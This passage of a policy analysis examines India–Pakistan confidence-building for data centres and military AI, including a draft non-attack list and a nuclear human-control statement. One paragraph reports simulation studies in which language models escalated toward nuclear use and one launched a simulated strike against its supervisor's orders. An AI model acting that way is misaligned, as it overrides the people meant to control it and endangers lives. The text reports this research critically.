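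If an army keeps copies of its data at five sites, destroying one gains the attacker little, which Just Security says makes heavy civilian harm harder to justify. But *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says that redundancy should not affect whether the attack offers a definite advantage in the first place, so on this view an army cannot make a site immune by copying its files.

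Experts have reached different conclusions about whether the Gulf strikes were lawful. Moffet and Travers call them likely war crimes. *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks the sites were very probably civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security gives no definite answer because so little is public about what the sites were running. That caution seems right on the facts, but because sites are presumed civilian, Iran needed evidence to the contrary before it fired, and it has not published any.

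India and Pakistan could not rely on these rules alone to protect their data centres. An Indian commander who reasonably believed that a site in Karachi was guiding drones could lawfully bomb it, and Pakistan could not know beforehand what he believed. The 1988 non-attack agreement avoids this problem because it protects nuclear sites whatever their military use.

### A draft ban on the 1988 model

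The illustrative draft below adapts the 1988 agreement to computing sites, meaning data centres or clusters of chips large enough to train or run AI systems at scale. No government has proposed this draft.

1. Each country will refrain from any action aimed at destroying, damaging or disabling a listed computing site in the other country, in peace or war. It will not help or encourage anyone else to take such action.
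2. A site qualifies if it can supply at least 20 megawatts to its computers, or if it holds AI chips with the combined capacity of at least 5,000 Nvidia H100s. The site includes power, cooling and network equipment that serves it alone.
3. Each country may list up to ten sites, whoever owns them, including sites under construction. No listed site may lie inside a military base.
4. The countries will exchange lists every 1 January, giving each site's name, owner, power capacity and coordinates to the nearest second. Either may add or replace a site during the year, and protection begins seven days after the other receives the entry.
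5. "Action" includes a cyber operation that damages equipment, destroys or alters data, or stops a site's services for more than an hour. It does not include copying data without those effects.
6. Neither country will run weapons, targeting or battlefield command systems at a listed site. A country that suspects a breach may ask for an explanation over the foreign secretaries' hotline and, if it is not satisfied, may end that site's protection on 30 days' notice.

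The definition in Article 2 is a compromise. A rival cares most about what a site is used for, but use can change in minutes and is invisible from outside. The number of chips is a better measure of what a site can do for AI, but a rival cannot count them from outside either. Electrical power is the easiest to check, because substations and cooling plant show up on satellite images, but a definition based on power also covers sites with little connection to AI. The Modern War Institute estimates that an ordinary data centre can need 20 megawatts or more.

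If each AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 20 megawatts would run roughly 13,000 chips. Five thousand chips would need 7.5 megawatts, so the second threshold covers smaller buildings packed with AI hardware. Both thresholds are guesses at what negotiators might accept. Lower thresholds would fill the lists with server rooms at banks and universities.

The draft protects only listed sites, whereas the 1988 ban covers "any" nuclear facility. Nuclear facilities are relatively few and most are distinctive, but data centres are numerous and often look like warehouses, so an air force could break a general ban without knowing it.

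The coordinates required under Article 4 would be far more precise than those on the 1999 nuclear lists. A second of latitude is about 31 metres, while the 1999 entries could be several kilometres out. Vague coordinates help conceal a secret bunker, but a large commercial data centre is hard to hide and its owner usually advertises it. Under the listing model set out earlier, disclosing its precise location adds little risk, and pilots would know exactly what to avoid, though a government with a hidden military cluster would leave it off the list.

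The seven-day delay prevents a government from listing a building while the other side's aircraft are on their way to it. The draft also drops the 1988 agreement's duty to report "any change", because operators replace chips and servers constantly.

Cyber operations need their own article because they are the easiest way to attack a computer, and a ban that covered only explosives would leave out the most likely form of sabotage. Banning all intrusion would fail at once, since both countries' intelligence services presumably try to read each other's data and would not stop. The distinction between copying data and damaging systems is less clear in practice than on paper. An intruder copying files can crash a system by mistake, and an operator whose cooling fails may not know for weeks whether malware was responsible. The words "aimed at" in Article 1 excuse accidental damage, but the victim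 has only the intruder's word that the damage was accidental.

Some of this overlaps with existing commitments. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) cites UN norms, developed since 2015, that states should not conduct cyber operations that damage critical infrastructure serving the public. Those norms are not binding and do not name specific sites. The ICRC is also developing a "digital emblem", a secure machine-readable marker for the computers of hospitals and certain humanitarian organisations. It would not cover most commercial data centres, but listed sites could carry a similar marker to warn intruders that the ban applies.

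Article 6 is the weakest part of the draft. Without it, each army would have a reason to move its most valuable software into protected buildings. But nobody could verify compliance with it without inspections, which India has resisted since the 1980s. The 30 days' notice at least puts time between an accusation and any attack, and a war as short as that of May 2025 would end before the notice expired. A government would also have to make its accusation in private and wait for a reply, which the 1988 agreement does not require.

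### A sample list entry

In October 2025 Google announced an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port on India's east coast, as part of an investment of about $15 billion over five years. The entry below uses public information about the hub.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Site | Google AI hub, Visakhapatnam, Andhra Pradesh |
| Coordinates | 17°42′N, 83°18′E (city only; a real entry would give the site to the nearest second) |
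| Owner | Google, working with the Indian firms AdaniConneX and Airtel |
| Power | About 1 gigawatt planned |
| AI chips | Not published; the site qualifies by power |
| Status | New development announced in 2025 |
| Military use | For the Indian government to declare |

City coordinates are too imprecise for such a ban. Visakhapatnam is also the headquarters of India's Eastern Naval Command, and a 6-kilometre circle around the point in the table, the worst case on the 1999 lists, would include the naval base. Pakistan could not agree to put that whole area off limits. With coordinates to the nearest second and a map of the boundary, it could promise to spare the data centre while keeping the base as a target.

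For the nuclear lists, the Indian government can report what its own reactors do. But to know which military programs were running at the site in the last row of this table, it would have to rely on its armed forces, and perhaps on Google. Article 6 would bind India, so the government would need a law or contract requiring Google to share that information.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A damaged reactor can spread radiation over the country that attacked it. This risk gave India and Pakistan a reason to spare each other's nuclear sites even without trust or an agreement. A burning data centre does little harm to its attacker. The Gulf strikes caused fires, water damage and lost data, but Iran suffered none of it. A ban on attacking computing sites would therefore depend more on fear of retaliation against similar targets.

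Neighbours' data centres have some indirect effects on each other, but these may not encourage restraint. Indian and Pakistani companies use few of the same local services, and the suspension of trade has given them less reason to share any. An attack would hurt a foreign company operating in both countries more than it would hurt the attacking country's economy.

Computing can also be moved quickly from one site to another, unlike a reactor's output. After the drone strikes, AWS advised its customers to shift their computing to other regions, and most were able to resume operations there from backups or surviving copies. India could move a logistics program to Singapore in an afternoon. This weakens the case for attacking a data centre, since the program may soon be running elsewhere. It also means that a list of buildings in India and Pakistan would miss some of the computing each country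 depends on.

UNIDIR warns that a country at war might feel compelled to strike a data centre in a neutral state if its enemy was using it. An India–Pakistan ban would not cover a site in the Gulf or Singapore, because the 1988 model applies only to facilities in the other country. The two governments could extend it to named sites abroad, but the host governments would want a say. Laws that require certain data to stay in the country would limit moves abroad, James Shires, co-director of the think tank Virtual Routes, told Desmarais. Such laws would also make domestic sites more important and a domestic ban more useful.

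The hardest difference to deal with between nuclear facilities and data centres is their military use. The 1988 agreement protects enrichment plants that can make material for bombs, but bombing one would not change the course of a four-day war, because the weapons already exist. A data centre might be processing drone footage for an artillery battery during the fighting, and a general who left it alone would have to accept losses among his own troops.

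The obvious remedy is to keep military computing in separate buildings. Moffet and Travers argue that states already have a duty to do so, just as they should not put a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea has a dedicated defence data centre, and according to Just Security, North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data. If India and Pakistan also separated their military computing, each could list its civilian sites and accept that its military ones were fair targets.

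Armies have reasons not to separate their computing from civilian computing. Commercial clouds offer better chips and more capacity than most defence ministries can buy, and Israel has defended its use of them on those grounds. Hickey and colleagues add that many companies currently cannot physically separate military work from civilian work, because both run on the same machines and only software keeps them apart. A rival would also have to believe the separation was real. Cloud systems are opaque even to the companies that run them, according to León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer quoted by The Intercept, so a company might promise in good faith that a building is civilian and be wrong.

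Foreign ownership protects a data centre only from countries that care about their relations with the owner's government. An Indian or Pakistani commander who bombed a data centre owned by Google would have to consider how the United States would react. Both governments value their relations with the United States, so this could partly replace the restraining effect of fallout. In the Gulf, American ownership made data centres more attractive targets, because Iran wanted to hurt American companies.

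A government must also know what it is listing. RUSI finds that most states lack a detailed picture of which critical services depend on which large data centres, and where those centres are. Cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say where they host each customer's work. India and Pakistan could require this information from operators, but the more they collected, the more valuable their records would be to foreign spies.

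### Indian and Pakistani computing capacity

India has far more computing to protect. Colliers, a property consultancy, counted about 1,263 megawatts of data-centre capacity in India's seven main markets in April 2025. By late that year the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises computing for researchers and start-ups, had more than 38,000 AI chips on offer. Both figures have probably grown since. Google's hub, if completed as planned, would add capacity equal to about four-fifths of the April 2025 total.

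In May 2025 Pakistan's government set aside 2,000 megawatts of electricity for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. This is the best-known figure for Pakistan and exceeds India's total capacity at the time, but it measures power that Pakistan hoped to sell to future customers, not the capacity of working computers. There is little public information on the capacity Pakistan actually runs, though it is certainly a small fraction of India's.

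India has more computing capacity at risk, but Pakistan would find it harder to absorb the loss of a site. If Pakistan had 60 megawatts in operation, a number chosen only for illustration, losing a 20-megawatt site would remove a third of its capacity. Losing a site of the same size would remove about 1.6% of India's 2025 total, and Indian companies would have many other sites to move to.

Pakistan's vulnerability gives it a reason to want a ban. However, its deterrence depends on threatening things India values, and India's data centres are becoming some of its most valuable buildings. Pakistan might see a ban on attacking them as a smaller version of India's proposals to spare cities and economic targets, which Pakistan rejected in the 1990s. Pakistani planners could also see data centres as useful targets in a limited war, since hitting one would hurt India's economy with far fewer deaths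 than hitting a city.

India has reasons both for and against extending the ban. It has more computing capacity to lose than Pakistan, and foreign investors would welcome the assurance. But it can absorb the loss of any one site, and its government has little wish to sign anything with Pakistan at present. Indian commanders may also prefer to keep Pakistani computing sites as targets, especially if Pakistan's army comes to rely on a few of them.

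The draft's limit of ten sites per country is meant to meet Pakistan's objection. Ten sites would probably cover all of Pakistan's large sites but only some of India's. Many Indian data centres would remain exposed, so Pakistan would keep most of its ability to threaten India's economy. India could object, correctly, that equal numbers give Pakistan more complete protection, but it might accept them if its ten sites included those that foreign companies most wanted protected.

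### Calls for protection and reasons for doubt

Several specialists want clearer protection for data centres. Inverarity, a researcher at the Open Data Institute, calls for an international legal framework covering data centres and seabed cables. Buzatu proposes talks among governments, armed forces, companies and civil society on the model of the Montreux Document, a 2008 statement of how existing law applies to private military companies. Such talks could clarify what a cloud company must do to separate military and civilian work. UNIDIR wants states and companies to agree on who is responsible for assessing and reducing the risks.

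These proposals mostly concern rules for all states. A general rule would carry more weight than a bilateral one and would cover neutral countries that host other states' computing. It would also take longer to negotiate and need the consent of powers that have just bombed data centres. A regional ban would not have to wait for a universal treaty, since India and Pakistan signed their nuclear agreement while diplomats in Geneva were failing to produce a global one.

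Shires told Desmarais that an agreement making such attacks illegal is "unlikely" if the opponents are openly willing to hit critical infrastructure. He suggests better air defence instead, though he admits that refineries and desalination plants would often get priority for it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones. It also notes that a deal with the host government cannot guarantee a site's physical safety. This is a reason to seek a deal with the likely attacker, if one is possible.

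Shires's doubt applies well to Iran and its enemies, who have no agreement to build on and have already attacked each other's infrastructure. It is less decisive for India and Pakistan, who showed in May 2025 that they can fight while treating a particular kind of target as off limits. It is less clear that they would spare data centres, because nothing in their record shows that either regards an attack on one as especially shocking.

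The Gulf strikes may make a ban harder to reach. Abbasi writes that any major cloud facility could now become a military target, but she recommends resilience and physical protection and does not suggest asking India for a promise not to attack. Planners who have watched drones cripple a cloud region may conclude that they need the same option. Yet seeing what an attack can do does not always lead to imitation. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor made Pakistan want a promise from India.

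### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a case that would count against a ban. It warns that one state might race to build an AI system that lets it dominate all others, or might lose control of that system. Rivals would have good reason to stop such a project before it succeeded, by methods ranging from spying and covert cyber-attacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Since every government can expect this response, the paper argues, none should gain from racing.

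They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. On this view, data centres should stay vulnerable, because a treaty that made them safe from attack would remove the main penalty for a reckless project, much as a perfect missile shield would weaken nuclear deterrence.

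The argument depends on governments being able to recognise a dangerous project in time and stop it without starting a war, and they may not be able to do either. A training run for a new chatbot may look much like one for something more threatening, and a country whose data centre is attacked may not accept that the attack was only preventive. The deterrent would also fail against a project that its owner had hidden or spread across many sites. Still, a government that believed a rival was close to decisive superiority would probably consider sabotage even if it had signed an agreement not to attack.

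The argument is weaker for India and Pakistan, because neither leads the race that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind. Bombing an Indian cloud region would mostly hurt banks and start-ups. That could change if an American company trained its most advanced models in India, but then China would have more reason than Pakistan to threaten the site, and a bilateral ban would not restrain China. If the two governments wanted to keep the option of sabotage in extreme cases, they could exclude sites that train models above an agreed size from the ban, but each would then need a way to learn what the other was training.

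### Site lists in proposed AI treaties

Proposals to limit advanced AI would also require lists of computing sites. Inspectors would use these lists to find the sites they need to check, whereas a non-attack list identifies sites that a rival has agreed not to attack.

The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt work towards AI far beyond human ability. Members would ban new training runs that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would locate AI chips and monitor their use. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

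The threshold is low so that a cheat would have to combine many unmonitored clusters or wait a very long time. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations. The draft ban's 5,000-chip threshold would be useless for this purpose, since 5,000 H100s could do the same work in less than three days.

The number of entries would differ just as widely. If each of the 38,000 chips offered by the IndiaAI Mission matched an H100, they could fill at most seven sites of 5,000 chips or 2,375 clusters of 16. Two foreign ministries could exchange a list of seven sites on a sheet of paper, but a list of 2,375 clusters would need a permanent staff and constant updates.

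A complete list of sites matters much more for an AI limit than for a ban on attacks. A government that leaves a warhead store off its nuclear list mostly endangers itself, but a large cluster left off an AI list may be where a government is breaking the treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce such agreements through hardware, explains that if a treaty sets a threshold of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, all computing above it must be verified. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls detecting undeclared sites a critical challenge, though it says the feasibility of training leading models under water remains unclear.

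A ban on attacks could make governments more willing to declare their sites, because it is dangerous to give an enemy a full and precise list. But the ban may conflict with the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would let members disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. If a country were suspected of cheating, its declarations could help others target its sites. An unconditional promise not to attack listed sites would rule out that form of enforcement, so negotiators would have to decide which agreement prevailed before any government handed over a list.

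## Declarations and advance notice for military AI

Two governments can at least agree on where a data centre is, because it stays in one place and shows up in satellite images. Military AI (AI used in weapons, intelligence, targeting, planning or command) is mostly software, and a rival may see only a drone in flight or a decision that came sooner than expected. A confidence-building measure for military AI therefore has to rest either on promises or on behaviour visible from outside.

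### What the two armed forces field

India has disclosed more than Pakistan. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni ran the Indian army's information systems during the May fighting. On 6 October 2025 he told reporters that the operation was India's first cross-border one to make heavy use of AI, according to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*. The army combined 23 applications into one picture of the battlefield. A predictive model used 26 years of data on Pakistani movements, together with live feeds, to estimate where a gun or missile unit would be along the border. Another program forecast wind and weather 48 hours ahead for long-range artillery. Sahni said a human stayed "in the loop", which normally means that a person must approve a strike.

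Sahni put the model's accuracy at 94%. He did not explain how the army measured this, and nobody outside the army has tested the figure. If he meant that 94% of predicted positions were correct, about three in every 50 would be wrong, and a commander would not know which. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) reported that Sahni also expected a large language model built for the army to be working within six months. He said the army had not aimed these tools at any one country and would use them on all of India's borders.

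Pakistan's air force opened a centre for AI and computing in 2020, and its army opened one for emerging technologies within its cyber command in 2022. Pakistan has not officially confirmed using AI in its weapons, according to South Asian Voices, an online policy magazine. Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan*, describe Pakistani investment as minimal and argue that India's lead is forcing Pakistan to follow.

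Pakistan's main claim about May 2025 is that India used autonomous weapons. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that September that one nuclear-armed state had used "autonomous munitions" against another for the first time, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*. General Chauhan partly confirmed this when he described Indian loitering munitions searching for radars near Sargodha. That search can fairly be called autonomous, but a weapon that homes in on radar signals does not need machine learning, and Chauhan did not say whether an operator approved each attack.

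Mirza and Mujahid write that the swarming drones India received in 2023 can target vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. A swarm that can find tanks could probably also target missile trucks, but this does not show that India bought the drones for that purpose. Accounts differ on where India has placed its 140 AI-based surveillance systems. South Asian Voices reports that they are on the border with Pakistan, while Mirza and Mujahid write that they are on the borders with both Pakistan and China.

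### How AI could make a crisis worse

In a 2025 paper to the UN on military AI, Pakistan warned that fighting at "machine speed" reduces the opportunities for diplomacy. It also warned that AI analysis of surveillance data could give a state false confidence that it can destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. Pakistan relies partly on missiles carried by trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. If its leaders believed, even wrongly, that Indian software could track the trucks, they would have a reason to disperse or even use the weapons early in a crisis.

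Autonomous behaviour is also easy to misread. When a piloted aircraft turns towards a border, the other side can assume that somebody chose the turn, but a drone that has lost its radio link may turn for a reason its own commanders don't know. The American political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn pointed out in 2021 that uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave makes it harder for states to signal to each other. The Kirana Hills affair already comes close to this problem. Sushant Singh argues in The Caravan that Chauhan's explanation that a weapon performed unpredictably only draws attention to the danger of accidental nuclear escalation.

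People can also trust a machine too much. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) discuss the case in the proceedings of a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI, held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system first misidentified the airliner, but the US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data were accurate and that a crew under stress misread them. The conduct of the commander of a second ship nearby is perhaps more instructive. He correctly judged the aircraft to be civilian but kept quiet because he trusted Aegis over his own judgment.

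Language models pose a further risk if officers ask them what to do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2024 experiment in which five models, including GPT-4, played national leaders who could negotiate, send messages, launch cyber-attacks or use nuclear weapons in a simulated world. All five showed some tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found cases in which a model launched a simulated nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders. These models are now old, and a simulation gives them far more authority than an army would. Still, the results are a reason to test how a military model handles crises before officers depend on it.

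The stakes are highest in nuclear warning and command. No public evidence shows that India or Pakistan has put AI into either, but a hypothetical example illustrates the concern. Suppose warning software examines 1,000 radar tracks a day and wrongly identifies one in 10,000 as an attack. It will raise a false alarm about every ten days, and officers will learn to discount it. If engineers cut the error rate to one in ten million, false alarms will come only about once in 27 years. The officers on duty when one comes may never have seen the software make a mistake, and they will have a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

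### Proposals since 2020

Horowitz, Kahn and Casey Mahoney proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in 2020, when most armed forces were only beginning to invest in it. They wanted the leading AI countries to be more open about their military research, and saw an advantage in measures that governments could easily change or drop. The next year Horowitz and Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, published a more concrete list. It included rules for marking autonomous systems, areas off limits to them, strict human control over nuclear launch, and an agreement on incidents modelled on the US–Soviet naval agreement of 1972. Most of the list concerns how machines behave where a rival can see them.

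The 2023 workshop was about foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Private companies build most of these models, so the participants looked for measures that both laboratories and governments could take. Besides hotlines and incident sharing, they proposed publishing "system cards" that describe what a model is for and where it fails, watermarking AI-generated content, and sharing data and tests. They also proposed table-top exercises and joint red-teaming, in which people from several organisations try to make a model misbehave.

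The United States issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023. The first version called for human control over nuclear use, but the version that other states joined that November left this out. Neither India nor Pakistan joined the declaration.

By 2025 the discussion had reached the UN. Pakistan's paper suggests that the UN Disarmament Commission, which wrote guidelines on confidence-building in 1988, should write new ones on military AI for global and regional use. It also proposes a ban on using AI to attack nuclear command networks or falsify their data, and a catalogue of military AI based on information states volunteer, perhaps followed by a UN register. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin record in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. Fujimoto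 and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and regard confidence-building as a nearer-term step.

Most of these measures need no inspectors, but a rival would be able to confirm very different amounts about them.

| Measure | Possible without inspection? | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that humans decide on nuclear use | Yes | Whether public doctrine agrees with it |
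| Marks on autonomous craft | Yes | Whether a craft carries the mark |
| Areas closed to autonomous craft | Yes | Radar tracks, if the area is closed to all unmanned craft |
| System cards | Yes | Little without access to the model |
| Watermarks on AI-generated content | Yes | Whether official videos and statements carry them |
| Table-top exercises | Yes | How the other side's officials reason |
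| Joint red-teaming | No, since testers need access to the model | How that version behaves |
| Shared data and tests | Yes | The results on its own systems |
| UN catalogue or register | Yes | Entries that match equipment on show |
| Ban on AI attacks against nuclear command networks | Yes, as a promise | Only an intrusion that it detects and can trace |

South Asian Voices applies some of these ideas to India and Pakistan. It recommends a bilateral code of conduct, unofficial talks, dedicated channels and risk reduction centres. It also lists obstacles, including mistrust, unequal technical ability and the fear of giving away an advantage. That fear is reasonable for both sides, because declarations would reveal how little military AI Pakistan has and help its engineers decide which Indian systems to copy or jam.

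### Why software resists advance notice

Advance notice works for events that are discrete, planned and visible. A software change is usually planned, but it is neither discrete nor visible. An overnight update can let a remotely piloted drone choose its own route, and the drone will look the same afterwards. If each of the Indian army's 23 applications received an update every two weeks, a duty to announce them would produce 598 notices a year, and Pakistan could not confirm any of them. Limiting the duty to "significant" updates would help little, since the sender would decide which ones were significant.

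Unlike a missile, software does not need a visible test. Engineers can run a targeting program through thousands of simulated battles indoors. Field trials do follow, but a distant observer would see only ordinary drone flights.

A rival cannot see how autonomous a system is, even while it operates. A pilot may steer a drone for most of its flight, with software taking over when jamming cuts the link. Radar shows the same track before and after the switch. Radio silence suggests that software is in control, but the drone may also be following a fixed route or using a link that the rival cannot detect.

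Nuclear inspectors have been able to use physical evidence. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty, which banned the SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can distinguish AI systems in this way. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

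Governments could exchange documents such as system cards, which describe what an AI model can do. Shoker and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard for outsiders to verify, and that adversaries may exaggerate or understate their models' abilities. In South Asia, the weaker side might exaggerate to deter an attack, while the stronger might understate to avoid alarming its rival. Cryptography could partly help. A program's "hash" is a short string of characters computed from its code, and any change to the code changes the string. If India gave Pakistan the hash of a drone's software, inspectors could later confirm that the software was still the same. But they would need access to the drone, and they could not learn from the hash what the program does.

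Limits on hardware avoid some of these problems because chips are physical objects, but such limits suit agreements about training large models better than agreements about battlefield software. A drone can run its AI on a cheap commercial chip, and Shoker and colleagues note that hardware controls don't affect how states use technology they already have. For India and Pakistan, rules about how machines behave near the border are more promising than limits on the technology inside them.

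### What the two governments have said and how they voted

In 1988, long before India had any military AI, its minister Natwar Singh warned the Conference on Disarmament that command systems were "in danger of becoming increasingly automated". India now opposes broad restrictions on military AI. Its 2025 paper for the UN Secretary-General, *UNSG Submission*, supports regulating how armed forces use AI but not the technology itself, so that developing countries keep access to it. The paper invokes the right of self-defence, says AI may help armies comply with the laws of war, and calls human judgement and oversight "essential". It does not mention confidence-building measures.

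India voted against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but for a new version in 2025. The 2023 resolution was the first on the subject in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 164 states voted in favour and India was one of five against (CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*). Pakistan supported it when it reached the full Assembly. The committee passed the new version on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, but it still wants negotiations to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a Geneva forum where decisions require consensus and any member can therefore block them.

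On the same day, the committee approved a wider resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. India supported it but abstained on two paragraphs because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict.

Pakistan wants binding rules, and in its 2025 paper it calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the laws of war. It says initiatives outside the UN lack universal participation, and it wants the Conference on Disarmament to take up the nuclear risks of AI, as it first proposed in 2023. That would be slow, because the Conference has produced no treaty since 1996. Both countries' positions fit the military balance. India is ahead in military AI, so it would give up more under a ban than Pakistan, which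 has more to gain from limits on its rival.

India and Pakistan took the same position on AI in nuclear command. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, by 118 votes to 9. Both countries were among the 44 that abstained, as was China, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The votes are a poor guide to governments' views on human control. The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Pakistan's paper supports the same principle and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament also put human judgement at the core of nuclear decisions, according to Ballawar's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine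 in Age of AI* (2026).

REAIM is a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. Pakistan endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from the Seoul summit in September 2024, but India did not. Support for the summits has since fallen elsewhere too. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document, and the United States and China did not sign.

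Pakistan had hoped that formal negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty would follow the 2026 review conference of the Geneva convention. That November, UN talks ended with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028 (Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). The agreement did not settle whether the regulations would be legally binding because of opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). India and Pakistan are therefore unlikely to get detailed rules from Geneva soon, which makes a modest bilateral step more useful.

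### A joint statement on nuclear decisions

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or provide for verification. India and Pakistan could make a similar but more detailed statement. The draft below, which neither government has proposed, is an illustration, as are the two measures that follow it.

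1. Only a person with lawful authority may decide to use a nuclear weapon.
2. No AI system may issue, alter or carry out a launch order without that decision.
3. Neither country will treat an AI system's warning as proof of an attack until a person has confirmed it from a source that does not depend on the same software.

The governments could issue the statement once, without waiting for a particular event, and repeat it every 1 January, when they exchange their nuclear lists. A government that wanted to withdraw would have to tell the other first.

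The third point goes further than the Lima statement because it covers what happens before a leader decides. If a prime minister makes the final choice based on one faulty alert, human control exists in form only. The third point could also do harm, because finding a second source takes time, and there may be no time if a missile is four minutes away. But both countries' nuclear forces are large and dispersed enough that waiting for the first impact would probably not disarm either of them.

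Neither side could check the other's software or watch its command posts. Each could compare the other's statement with its published doctrine, budgets and officers' speeches, and ask about contradictions. A government could easily evade its commitment by giving an officer only a few seconds to approve whatever the computer recommends, or by running its "independent" source through the same program. The statement would do more to influence debate inside each government, because a general who later wanted an automated response would have to ask the prime minister to break a public promise.

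India's usual objection about China is weaker here, because China has already accepted the principle, though in a statement with the United States. The draft also avoids the dispute over first use. If a joint text is politically impossible, India and Pakistan could each make their own statement on an agreed day. Their separate moratoriums on nuclear testing take much the same form and have lasted since 1998.

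### Notice of exercises with autonomous systems

The 1991 agreement on exercises covers formations of many thousands of soldiers, but a few dozen people can launch a swarm of drones. India's military said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places on the night of 8–9 May 2025, so an officer who sees 40 take off across the line may well expect an attack.

A simple trigger for advance notice would be an exercise in which 20 or more unmanned aircraft or vehicles operate together within 25 kilometres of the Line of Control. The rule should not depend on whether they are autonomous, since the other side could not tell. The army holding the exercise would send a form to the other side's DGMO seven days ahead, and the two DGMOs could clear up questions in their Tuesday call.

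| Item | Sample notice |
|---|---|
| Dates | 9–12 March 2027, daylight only |
| Area | Within 10 km of a named town; no craft within 5 km of the Line of Control |
| Craft | About 40 unmanned aircraft, none over 25 kg |
| Height | Below 1,000 metres |
| Weapons | None carried |
| If the radio link fails | Craft turn away from the line and land |
| Contact | Duty officer in the DGMO's office |

Pakistan or India could check most of this against what its observers and radar detect. It could roughly count the craft, time their flights and see how close they came. It could not confirm the row on weapons from a distance, and it could check the row on lost links only if a link failed within its view.

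An army could evade the rule by flying 19 drones or by calling an exercise a patrol. A clause that counts all craft flown within 10 kilometres of each other on the same day would close the first gap. The second is harder to close because both armies use drones for routine surveillance and India uses them against infiltrators. India would not agree to announce those operations, so the agreement would have to exempt them, and an army that wanted to cheat could claim the exemption. Like the 1991 agreement, the rule would work mainly for an army that wants the other side to understand its exercise.

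Advance notice also has a military disadvantage, because the rival learns when to switch on its receivers and record the drones' signals, which can help its engineers jam them later. Armies could hold their most sensitive trials more than 25 kilometres from the line, where no notice is required. Avoiding notice this way would be acceptable, because drones far from the line are less likely to alarm anyone.

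### Marking and keep-out rules for drones

India and Pakistan could extend the 10-kilometre limit in their 1991 airspace agreement to unmanned aircraft over 25 kilograms, and require smaller ones to stay 1 kilometre from the Line of Control. The rule would apply to every peacetime flight, so neither side would have to notify the other. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in ten minutes and 1 kilometre in one minute. The 1-kilometre limit would give almost no warning of an attack, but a soldier who saw a drone inside it would know that something had gone wrong or that the other side was breaking the rule.

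Small drones should have to stay only a short distance from the border, because armies are unlikely to keep a rule that stops them watching it, as the collapse of the Korean no-fly zone suggests. A camera can still see an enemy post from a kilometre away, particularly from a height.

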